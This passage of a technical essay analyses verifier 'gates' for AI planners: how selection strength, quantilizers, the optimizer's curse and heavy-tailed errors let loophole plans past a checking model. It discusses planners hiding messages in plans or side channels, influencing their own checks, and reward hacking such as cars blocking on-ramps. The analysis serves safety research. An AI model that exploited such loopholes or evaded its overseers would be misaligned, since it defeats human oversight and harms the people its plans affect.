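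Ammann accepts such limits. She thinks the approach suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers of people, and she doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots.

DNA synthesis is more contested. Hatfield-Dodds said that formally verifying that a sequence is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, noting that much human RNA remains unexplained. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal Hatfield-Dodds was criticising, replied that it doesn't require such a proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. This avoids modelling the human body, but the machine couldn't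 make any new sequence until the board approved it, including those for new medicines that people might want a powerful planner to design.

The lack of existing examples also counts against the approach. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that today's DNA synthesis machines come with no formal guarantee that they can't make smallpox, and that drones come with no proof that they can't cause harm. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were remotely practical, some would probably exist already. Ammann answers that AI will make the formal work much cheaper. That may well be right for proofs, but Dickson expects modelling and specification to be the hardest parts. She hopes that AI assistants will draft the models and human experts will audit them.

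Some conservatism comes only from the method of calculation, and more computing power can reduce it. One example is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values each quantity could take. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a naive interval calculation treats the two copies of x as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into ten equal parts and treating each separately narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1. davidad proposed a certified algorithm that splits cases in this way, with AI heuristics to speed it up. Bad heuristics could slow the calculation but couldn't make the bound false, so it is safe to let an untrusted AI supply the heuristics. Splitting wouldn't help with the pedestrian, because there the range reflects what the model's builders don't know.

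The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If the model allows a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step and people accept 1% overall, the verifier can approve at most ten steps, even if the true risk is zero. Using short plans and renewing them often partly solves this, but the accepted risk still accumulates over successive plans.

Even a verifier with very good information might have to refuse some safe plans. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a related result about AI systems that make claims, though not about world models. Under its strict definitions, a system that never makes a false claim, and that people assume never does, must fail on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. The result doesn't show how common such problems are.

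The people who read the plans may be the hardest thing to overapproximate. A planner could hide a message in an otherwise acceptable plan, and a model of the plan's physical effects wouldn't include the message's effect on its readers. Ammann proposes that the verifier also prove that the plan is the only solution to the task. The planner could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, she would instead limit how much information the choice of plan can convey.

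One commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and letting them consult the system at most N times. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and the planner might also send information through its response time or energy use.

Dalrymple expected that if a main hypothesis behind his design were false, people would find out before deployment, and the project would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible if the set of models is too wide, since people will notice when the gate refuses everything. If the set is too narrow, people get no such warning, because the gate passes useful plans, and perhaps harmful ones, and the project looks like a success from outside. If the gate keeps refusing good plans, people will also want to remove the models responsible.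 If they choose which models to remove by looking at the planner's refused proposals, the planner will have some influence over what the set leaves out.

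## How far choosing among plans can multiply a rare error

If nobody can show that the set of models contains the true one, people have to expect some loophole plans to pass the gate. But whatever the planner's goal, there is a limit to how far it can raise their frequency above the base rate.

Let R(x) be the probability of plan x under a reference distribution over passing plans, such as the ones a group of trusted engineers would write. Let P(x) be the probability that the planner submits x. Suppose that no plan is more than 2^k times as likely under the planner as under the reference distribution, so that P(x) ≤ 2^k · R(x) for every x. Let L be the set of loophole plans and b the base rate, which is the sum of R(x) over L. Summing over the plans in L gives

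P(L) = Σ P(x) ≤ 2^k · Σ R(x) = 2^k · b.

The number k is the planner's *selection strength* in bits, and each extra bit doubles the cap. If the base rate is one in a billion, a planner with 10 bits submits a loophole plan at most about once in a million choices. With 20 bits, the cap is about one in a thousand. With 30 bits, the cap exceeds 1, so it no longer limits how often loophole plans are submitted.

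A planner that selects blindly picks loophole plans at the base rate. A perfect adversary reaches the cap by making every loophole plan 2^k times as likely and lowering the probability of the other plans to compensate. Disagreements about how adversarial a planner is are mostly about where it falls between these two rates, which depends on how its goal correlates with hidden harm. It could even fall below the base rate if its goal happens to favour safe plans.

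### Taking the best of n plans

The simplest way to keep the selection strength known is to draw n plans independently from the reference distribution and let the planner pick one. The planner can pick x only if x is among the n plans drawn, which has probability at most n · R(x). So 2^k = n, whatever rule the planner uses. Twenty bits correspond to about a million plans.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the chosen plan when the highest-scoring sample is chosen and no two plans tie. Let F(x) be the chance that a random plan scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then picks x with probability F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n. Since F(x) − F⁻(x) = R(x), the chance that a random plan is x, and neither F(x) nor F⁻(x) exceeds 1, this probability is at most n · R(x).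 It can be much less. If there are only two plans and they are equally likely, taking the best of a million samples at most doubles the probability of either one.

For rare plans, the actual rate of selection can be close to the cap. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%. The rare output is the least acceptable, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. The highest-scoring of 10 samples is the rare output 18% of the time, against a cap of 20%. With 100 samples, the rare output is chosen 87% of the time.

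Real systems can stay much further below the cap. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied an arrangement much like a gate, in which a learned filter removes responses it considers unsafe and a learned reward model picks the best of the rest. They sampled 256 responses from a language model to each of 714 adversarial test prompts, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the chosen response was unsafe. With one sample, 9.1% of the choices were unsafe. With 256 samples, the rate was 13.4%, about 1.5 times as high, although the cap would have allowed every choice to be unsafe. When they ranked the same 256 responses with a different reward model, the rate was 6.8%, lower than with one sample.

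The same authors also built a toy problem in which about one passing response in 40 is unsafe, but the scores of unsafe responses vary much more than those of safe ones. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

These results assume that the samples are independent. Wachi and colleagues note that a search that uses earlier scores to steer later attempts might amplify errors more, though they didn't test this. A planner that writes its own plans can easily exceed the selection strength of any practical k. If it makes each of the 1,000 words in a plan 1.1 times as likely as the reference distribution does, the whole plan becomes about 10^41 times as likely, which is a selection strength of 137 bits.

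### Limits on the average

AI developers often limit how far training moves a model from its starting point by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P(x)/R(x)) over the plans the planner submits. This average can stay small even if the ratio is very large for a few plans, so the penalty protects much less against rare errors.

The table uses an assumed base rate of one in a billion. Each limit is just loose enough for the planner to choose at random from the better half of the reference plans.

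| Limit on the planner | Highest possible chance of a loophole plan |
|---|---|
| No plan more than twice as likely as under the reference | 2 in a billion |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 1 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 1 bit | About 1 in 24 |

The chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared ratio over the reference distribution, minus 1. It penalises large ratios more heavily than the KL divergence does, but still allows some. Wachi and colleagues prove a general bound for it.

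Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward in training despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

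### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is an agent whose method of choosing enforces the cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't mention crashes. An agent that maximises profit might cause a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick at random from the most profitable tenth of the strategies that people might use.

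Sampling from the top-ranked fraction q of a trusted distribution makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the selection strength is at most log2(1/q) bits. If costs are never negative, the expected cost also rises by a factor of at most 1/q, which is tenfold for q = 0.1. This holds even if the ranking is badly wrong or a hostile planner supplied it.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when people know only that costs are never negative and that the average cost under the trusted distribution is at most c. A single action x could account for all of that cost, and an agent that made x ten times as likely would then have an expected cost of 10c. To guarantee a limit on expected cost, people therefore have to cap how many times as likely the agent can make any action, compared with the trusted distribution. Under such a cap, an agent does best by raising the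 probability of its favourite actions to the maximum, as a quantilizer does. With a tenfold cap, a quantilizer's actions rank on average at the 95th percentile, while the best of 10 samples averages about the 91st.

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to quantilizers, asked why the agent should pick at random instead of always taking the action at the 95th percentile. Always taking that action is a problem because it puts all the probability on a single action. If that action has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, the selection strength is about 30 bits.

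In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated games, giving the agents goals that differed from the real objective. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, but it is rewarded for being far to the right. An agent that fully optimised this reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.

In all three games, quantilizers based on human demonstrations beat the full optimisers on the real objective. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations in only one game, which involved a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the trusted distribution and only approximated the ideal choice. He also says that other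 researchers had independently developed quantilization as a way to plan with a learned world model.

### The reference distribution

To use the cap, people need a reference distribution they trust and a base rate they know. Showing with 95% confidence that the base rate is at most one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a single loophole plan. People would have to find out what each plan does in reality, because the checking model's accuracy is in doubt. After only 3,000 clean trials, 10 bits of selection would make the cap useless.

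Finding and fixing the loopholes also takes a lot of labelling if there are many kinds. A theorem in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) implies that if there are 1,000 groups of bad outputs, 1,800 labelled examples will leave at least a dozen groups uncovered with a probability of at least 95%, even if every example comes from a bad group and the groups are equally likely.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it is risky to train a model to imitate trusted people, which is the obvious way to get a large supply of reference plans. They show that a KL limit stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. A careful predictor has to allow for surprises, so it may give a probability of one in a million to a harmful plan that the trusted person would never choose.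 The cap then limits how far the agent can multiply the predictor's probability, even though the person's is zero. Experiments with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice, although the systems of 2024 were too weak to show it exactly. The paper proposes that an agent should instead avoid any action that the trusted person might not take.

An untrusted model would be an even worse source. If it has learned to write loophole plans, most of its samples might be harmful before any selection. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggested using a language model without reinforcement learning. Another noted that such models learn partly from fiction, which skews their predictions of what people would do.

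### Repeated choices

The cap applies to a single choice. If each plan has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a loophole plan, the cap on the total risk after 1,000 plans is about 1.

Choices that cause harm in combination are more dangerous. Suppose a trading strategy is ruinous only if it takes the same unusual position ten days in a row, and trusted traders take that position on one day in ten, independently each day. The chance that they take it on all ten days is one in 10 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks the position highest would take it every day. Each day's choice stays within the tenfold cap, but the whole sequence becomes 10 billion times as likely. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

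People could avoid this by setting one limit for the whole series. But if they spread 20 bits evenly over 1,000 plans, each plan could be at most about 1.4% more likely than under the reference distribution. This makes it harder to rely on short plans that the planner renews often, which was one way to keep a sound model from becoming too cautious.

### How much performance is lost

A capped planner is useful only if good plans are much more common than loophole plans. If a fraction u of the reference plans is good enough, a quantilizer can pick from that best fraction, and the risk of picking a loophole plan is at most b/u. When one reference plan in a million is good enough and one in a billion is a loophole plan, the risk is at most one in a thousand. But people may want a powerful planner because it finds plans that engineers would almost never think of. In that case u could be smaller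 than b, and the cap would offer no protection.

Sources differ on how practical quantilizers are. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. A writer of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem in a reply to a reader. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thought it shouldn't be hard to make one from a language model, but expected it to perform too poorly. These views are compatible, because drawing samples and picking from the best of them is simple, while training a model to behave like a quantilizer is harder, since training can change the probability of a rare plan by an unknown factor.

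Recent work on milder optimisation mostly concerns language models and learned rewards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a case in which the loss from taking the best of n samples is at least proportional to √n times the reward model's error, up to a maximum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that picks at random from the n samples, favouring those with high scores, which gives developers finer control over the trade-off between reward and divergence. The cap of n still applies because this method also chooses among n samples.

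Other methods change what the system optimises. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the choice among samples more pessimistic and proves that this helps in a simplified setting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains for the worst case over a set of possible rewards, much as a verifier with a credal set judges a plan by the model in the set under which the plan does worst. *MONA* (2025) shortens the period over which an agent optimises, which removes its incentive to exploit errors through long sequences of actions. But it gives no guarantee, because the agent may take the first steps of such a sequence by accident and then exploit the rest.

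A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that developers need both limits on how far a system drifts and a more reliable reward. The experiments by Wachi and colleagues support this. With the reward model that favoured safe responses, their milder method chose an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Weaker selection makes the worst case less bad but gives up some of the benefit of a good ranking.

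### Unique solutions and limited information

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes uniqueness proofs as a defence against hidden messages, but they would also prevent a planner from choosing strategically among passing plans. Even a planner that knew every flaw in the checking model could only submit the one solution or decline.

That solution may still be a loophole plan, because the verifier proves it unique and safe only relative to the checking model. If the learned chess rules omit *en passant* capture, and the only policy that meets the requirements under those rules relies on that omission, even a planner that isn't trying to lose would have to submit it.

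The way people make a solution unique also matters. Most tasks have many solutions, and a natural way to narrow them to one is to ask for the cheapest or fastest plan that passes. This is goal-driven selection at full strength, with people supplying the goal, and it may select a plan that looks cheap because of an error in the model. People could instead put all possible plans in a random order and ask for the first that passes. That selection would be blind, but the plan would probably be mediocre, and the verifier would have to prove that every earlier plan fails.

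The option to decline gives the planner little power to cause harm. Suppose one task in a million has a loophole plan as its only solution, and people set a million tasks. They should expect one loophole plan. The planner could decline all the other tasks, so that every plan people carried out was harmful, but it couldn't raise the expected number of loophole plans above one. It would regain some influence if people reworded a task each time it declined. If ten wordings had ten different solutions, the planner could choose among ten plans, and the chance of a loophole plan could rise tenfold.

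Ammann's looser alternative limits the entropy of the planner's choice, which is the average amount of information it conveys. Picking from a list of 2^k plans conveys at most k bits. If someone else drew the list from the reference distribution, this is the same as taking the best of 2^k samples, and the same cap applies. If the planner wrote the list, the limit doesn't stop loophole plans, because a planner that always submits the same one conveys no information. Entropy is also an average, like KL divergence, so a planner that submits a standard plan 999 times out of 1,000 and a loophole plan once conveys only about 0.01 bits per choice.

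## When the planner's goal is correlated with hidden harm

How close a planner comes to the cap of 2^k times the base rate depends on how the quantity it selects for is related to hidden harm. The two can be related without anyone intending it, and even if the planner has no information that a checking model exists.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose people ask for the plan with the highest predicted value, and the predictions contain random errors that average zero for every plan. The prediction for a plan named in advance will be right on average, but the prediction for the winning plan will be too high on average, because a plan is more likely to win if its error raises its predicted value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis.

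*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who believes it expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

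Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. Let v be an option's true value and e its estimate. If option i has the highest estimate and option j is truly the best, then

e(i) − v(i) ≥ e(i) − v(j) ≥ e(j) − v(j).

The first inequality holds because j is worth at least as much as i, and the second because i has the higher estimate. Since j doesn't depend on the estimates, the last expression averages zero, so the first averages at least zero. The proof doesn't depend on who proposed the options or why.

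The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse therefore weakens more slowly than they first thought as the options' values move apart.

It is also weaker when the checking model makes the same errors about every plan, because selection picks out errors that vary from plan to plan. If the model underestimates the risk of every plan by the same amount, no plan gains an advantage, and people can discover the bias by testing almost any sample of plans.

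*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the option with the highest estimate may well be the best choice, even though the forecast of its value is too optimistic. This bias matters for a gate because people use its forecasts. If a laboratory always picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk and adds up those predictions over a year, the total will be too low, and the laboratory may accept a risk that it would otherwise have refused.

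The usual remedy is to discount the winning score. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then on average half of any plan's score is true value. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 but is worth only about 2.3, so halving the score corrects the forecast. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the score would be true value. To make this correction, people therefore need to know how widely both true values and errors vary, and Ben-Haim asks where they would get those distributions.

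### Light and heavy tails

Stronger selection still helps in that example. The best of a million plans is worth about 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000, because extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution.

Kwa and colleagues proved more general results about keeping only the plans for which V + X exceeds a threshold, where V is a plan's true value and X is an independent error. If the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. But if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the average V of the selected plans eventually falls back to the average across all plans. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though its severity depends on how bad the average plan is.

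The results differ because the likely cause of a high total depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a very large error is so much rarer than a moderate one that a high total usually includes some true value. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high total most likely comes from a single extreme error, so the plan's true value could be almost anything.

Suppose half of all plans are good and worth 1, and the other half are worth 0. The table compares normal errors, with a standard deviation of 1, and heavy-tailed errors that exceed x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. The two kinds of error have different averages, so only the trend down each column matters.

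| Plans scoring above | Share that are good, normal errors | Share that are good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 50.5% |

*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly this happens when people pick the highest-scoring of N samples. For the heavy-tailed errors in this example, the formula implies that the best of 10,000 plans is less than one percentage point more likely to be good than a plan picked at random. With normal errors, the best of 10,000 is good about 98% of the time. More sampling would still help, but the failure rate would fall more slowly than any power of N.

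It is hard to know which case applies to a checking model. If the model predicts a probability of harm, its error can't exceed 1, so the error has no tail. But the size of a harm can still be heavy-tailed. Two plans may each have a 1% chance of causing an outbreak, but one outbreak would infect ten people and the other a million. A gate that limits only the probability of harm treats these plans alike. Kwa and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with a stock-trading agent. If its designers limit the reward to a fixed range to remove the heavy tail, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

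### A pass mark differs from a score to maximise

Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold could describe an agent that picks at random from the acceptable actions. A planner that picks blindly from the plans that pass a gate is such an agent, so only the pass mark determines how strongly the process selects for predicted safety. If one proposal in 100 passes, the gate applies less than 7 bits of selection, however many plans the planner considers.

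If people instead tell the planner to maximize predicted safety, every extra plan it considers adds selection on the safety score. With heavy-tailed errors, a strong planner would end up with plans whose predicted safety was almost entirely error. A moderate pass mark avoids this, but for the same reason, raising the mark isn't always safer. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, plans that clear a mark of 10 are worse than plans that clear a mark of 2.

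The planner can still optimize for its own goal without limit among the plans that pass. This is safe if the goal and hidden harm are independent among those plans, because selecting for the goal then doesn't change the expected hidden harm. If they are related, the pass mark does not limit how far the planner can exploit the relationship.

### The correlation formula

Let G be the value of a passing plan to the planner and H its hidden harm. Let ρ be their correlation across the reference distribution of passing plans, and σ the standard deviation of H. If G and H are jointly normal, a plan's hidden harm equals the average of H, plus ρσ times the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its own average, plus a remainder that is independent of G. Selecting on G doesn't change the average of this remainder.

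If the planner picks the plan with the highest G out of n, that plan's G exceeds the average by E(n) standard deviations, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. The plan's expected hidden harm, measured from the average for passing plans, is therefore

ρ × σ × E(n).

E(n) is about 1.54 for 10 plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. The table gives the extra hidden harm in units of σ.

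| Correlation ρ | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.65 | −0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

The bottom row describes an adversary that selects directly for hidden harm. A planner with a correlation of 0.5 does half as much extra harm on average, whatever its goal. So under these assumptions, ρ is a natural measure of how adversarial a planner is. ρ can also be negative, and then a more powerful planner is safer than a blind one.

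Under a normal distribution, extra selection adds harm slowly, and going from 1,000 plans to a million increases it by only half. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when the tails of the reward distribution fall off roughly like exp(−x^θ), the expected reward from the best of n samples grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The same limit applies to hidden harm. The normal case is θ = 2, but if θ were 1/2, going from 1,000 plans to a million could quadruple the harm.

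The averages in the table also understate the danger when people mainly fear rare disasters. Suppose a plan violates the safety specification if its hidden harm is more than five standard deviations above average, which is true of about one passing plan in 3.5 million. If the planner takes the best of a million plans by its own goal, a correlation of 0.1 makes a violation about ten times as likely. A correlation of 0.5 makes it about 6,000 times as likely, or roughly one in 600. That is still much less often than the adversary, which finds a violation about one time in four.

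People could try to measure ρ before relying on a planner. To distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero with reasonable confidence, they would need about 400 plans and would have to find out how much real harm each one does. That may be practical in a simulator much better than the checking model, but they would presumably use such a simulator as the checking model unless it was too slow.

### When loophole plans score well

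The formula works badly when hidden harm is all or nothing, as it often is with a loophole. Suppose one in a million passing plans uses a loophole. The planner scores plans by how well they serve its goal, and the scores of ordinary plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of loophole plans have the same standard deviation but a mean of 3, perhaps because these plans skip a slow step that a safe plan would need.

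About one ordinary plan in a million scores above 4.75, compared with about 4% of loophole plans. Because ordinary plans are a million times as common, loophole plans make up about 4% of the plans above that score. About one ordinary plan in a billion scores above 6, compared with one loophole plan in 740, so loophole plans make up about 58% of the plans above that score.

The result is very sensitive to the average advantage of loophole plans:

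| Average score advantage of loophole plans | Share above 4.75 | Share above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 770 million |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 58% |

If loophole plans have no advantage, they make up one in a million submitted plans, however selective the planner is. With an advantage of 3, a planner that picks the best of a million plans will submit a loophole plan about 4% of the time. An adversary that could recognise loophole plans would submit one 63% of the time, which is how often a million plans include at least one.

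With stronger selection, the two planners become more alike. Only about one plan in 430 million scores above 6. A sample of that size would contain hundreds of loophole plans, so an adversary would almost always find one. But a planner that simply picked from the plans scoring above 6 would submit a loophole plan more than half the time, even though deception was not its goal. People who saw only the results might have trouble telling the two planners apart.

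The correlation between score and loophole status in this example is only 0.003. Someone who measured that correlation and applied the normal formula would predict about a 0.0016% chance that the best of a million plans is a loophole plan, when the true chance is about 4%. They probably couldn't measure the correlation anyway, because distinguishing 0.003 from zero would take more than 400,000 plans, and a sample of that size would probably contain no loophole plans.

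These percentages depend on the scores remaining normal up to six standard deviations from the average, which nobody could easily verify. They also depend on both kinds of plan having equally variable scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and incorrect answers whose scores have normal distributions. If the correct answers have the higher average but the incorrect ones are more variable, taking the best of n samples helps at first and later does harm. With averages μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

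n = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If theirs is 1.1, it comes at about 5 × 10^21, far more than anyone could draw. A small difference in variability can therefore determine whether the method fails within a few samples or never fails in practice.

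The same thing can happen with loophole plans that are unattractive on average. Suppose their scores average 1 lower than those of ordinary plans but have twice the standard deviation. If one in a million passing plans is again a loophole plan, loophole plans make up about 19% of the passing plans that score above 6 and 96% of those that score above 7. So engineers would have to know how well the best loophole plans achieve the planner's goal, not just show that a typical one achieves it poorly.

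### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a closely related problem. Designers often train a system to maximise a proxy reward because they can't write down exactly what they want. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that occur under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

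Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small number of autonomous cars to share a road with simulated human drivers. The true aim was to reduce total commuting time, but the cars were trained to maximise average speed as a proxy. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, since traffic moves faster when there are fewer jams. The trained cars, however, blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Measured by the true reward, the result was about 25 times as bad as the base policy.

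The same pattern appeared in four other settings: a pandemic simulator, a simulator of insulin treatment, a language model trained on a learned reward, and a simple grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted optimisation of the proxy reduced the true reward below the base policy's. The experiments show that a real correlation can be a poor guide to what an optimiser will do. They don't indicate how common the problem is, because the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators came from earlier research on reward hacking.

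A gate could face the traffic problem if its checking model omitted the queues on the ramps. The fastest plans would be the ones that blocked the ramps, and the checking model would pass them. Yet the correlation formula would imply that a stronger planner is safer, because in ordinary plans high speeds would go with short queues, giving the planner's goal a negative correlation with hidden harm.

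The paper's main theorem, which does not assume normality, gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. The bound rises with the proxy reward and falls as the system's behaviour moves away from the base policy, measured by chi-squared divergence. With a stronger correlation, the system can move further before the guarantee disappears.

Similar reasoning gives an upper limit on hidden harm, and comparing it with the formula shows how much the formula's result depends on assuming normality. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the planner picks the best of 1,000 plans. If the goal and hidden harm are jointly normal, the expected extra harm is 0.32σ. If people know only the correlation and the standard deviation, it could be as high as about 22σ. Even with a correlation of zero, it could be about 22σ, because the harm could be concentrated in the few plans that serve the goal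 best. Selecting for the goal is sure to leave hidden harm unaffected only if the two are independent, which zero correlation doesn't imply.

In the insulin simulator, the proxy put too much weight on reducing the cost of insulin. The trained system was somewhat more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin at each step. No single choice looked unusual, but the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't improve on the base policy by penalising differences from it in individual choices, but when they penalised differences in the states that patients reached, the true reward rose well above the base policy's. In a plan with many steps, a small correlation with harm at each step can therefore add up to a large hidden harm, which people may miss if they compare the plan with ordinary practice one step at a time.

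### Correlations that fail at the extremes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising a measure too much is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third, *benign* case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy and optimisation remains useful.

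Earlier results mostly assumed that the discrepancy was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if both the goal and the discrepancy are light-tailed. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation does harm.

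A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues makes light-tailed errors look less reassuring, at least if one cares about the average true value of the selected plans. True values have a standard normal distribution. Mediocre plans, those worth between −1 and 1, receive a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, while the evaluator judges every other plan exactly. The errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero for plans of every value. But a mediocre plan with a large positive error reaches a high score far more often than an excellent plan does, so almost all the top scorers are mediocre. The paper gives the limit of their average value as 0. It should be 1, because the mediocre plans that pass a high threshold are mostly worth close to 1, but the conclusion still holds, since the average can't rise beyond that however strongly people select.

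A small change to the example makes selection harmful. If the evaluator makes errors only about plans worth between −2 and −1, almost all the very highest-scoring plans will come from that range, and choosing at random would be better. This could easily happen with a checking model that is accurate about simple, well-understood plans but erratic about complicated ones, if the complicated ones are also more dangerous. Even if the model were unbiased for every kind of plan, the plans it rated safest could still be mostly dangerous.

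Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why language models got worse in earlier experiments when developers optimised them too hard against a learned reward. The reward models Kwa's team examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, and if those errors had also been independent of true quality, the decline shouldn't have happened. The team suggests that researchers might build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people want. The equivalent for a gate would be a checking model whose errors are unrelated to the planner's goal, which is harder to arrange if people don't know that goal.

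Developers could instead test planners under gradually stronger selection and stop when the results get worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It finds that, for a class of selection methods that includes taking the best of n, strengthening selection can make the true reward improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. Because the direction changes at most once, developers can search efficiently for the best strength.

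This works well if the decline is visible when it begins. In the loophole example with a score advantage of 3, a planner that picks the best of 1,000 plans submits a loophole plan about once in 2,500 attempts. A team that ran a few hundred trials at this setting would probably see none, and might also see the plans improve at their intended task. If the team then let the planner choose from a million plans, about one submission in 28 would be a loophole plan.

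## Why a goal and a loophole may be linked

People can often predict how much better loophole plans serve a planner's goal, even though this is hard to measure. If the safety specification makes the goal harder to achieve, plans that evade the specification will tend to achieve the goal better. Loophole plans may also provide things that help with almost any goal, such as money or continued operation.

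### The shadow price of a limit

Suppose a factory planner maximises profit, and the safety specification limits emissions to 100 units. If the most profitable plan would emit only 80 units, the limit doesn't reduce profit. If it would emit 150, the planner has to give up some profit to comply, and it could recover part of that profit if people raised the limit. Economists then call the limit *binding*, and the profit gained from each extra unit of permitted emissions, say £5,000, is its *shadow price*.

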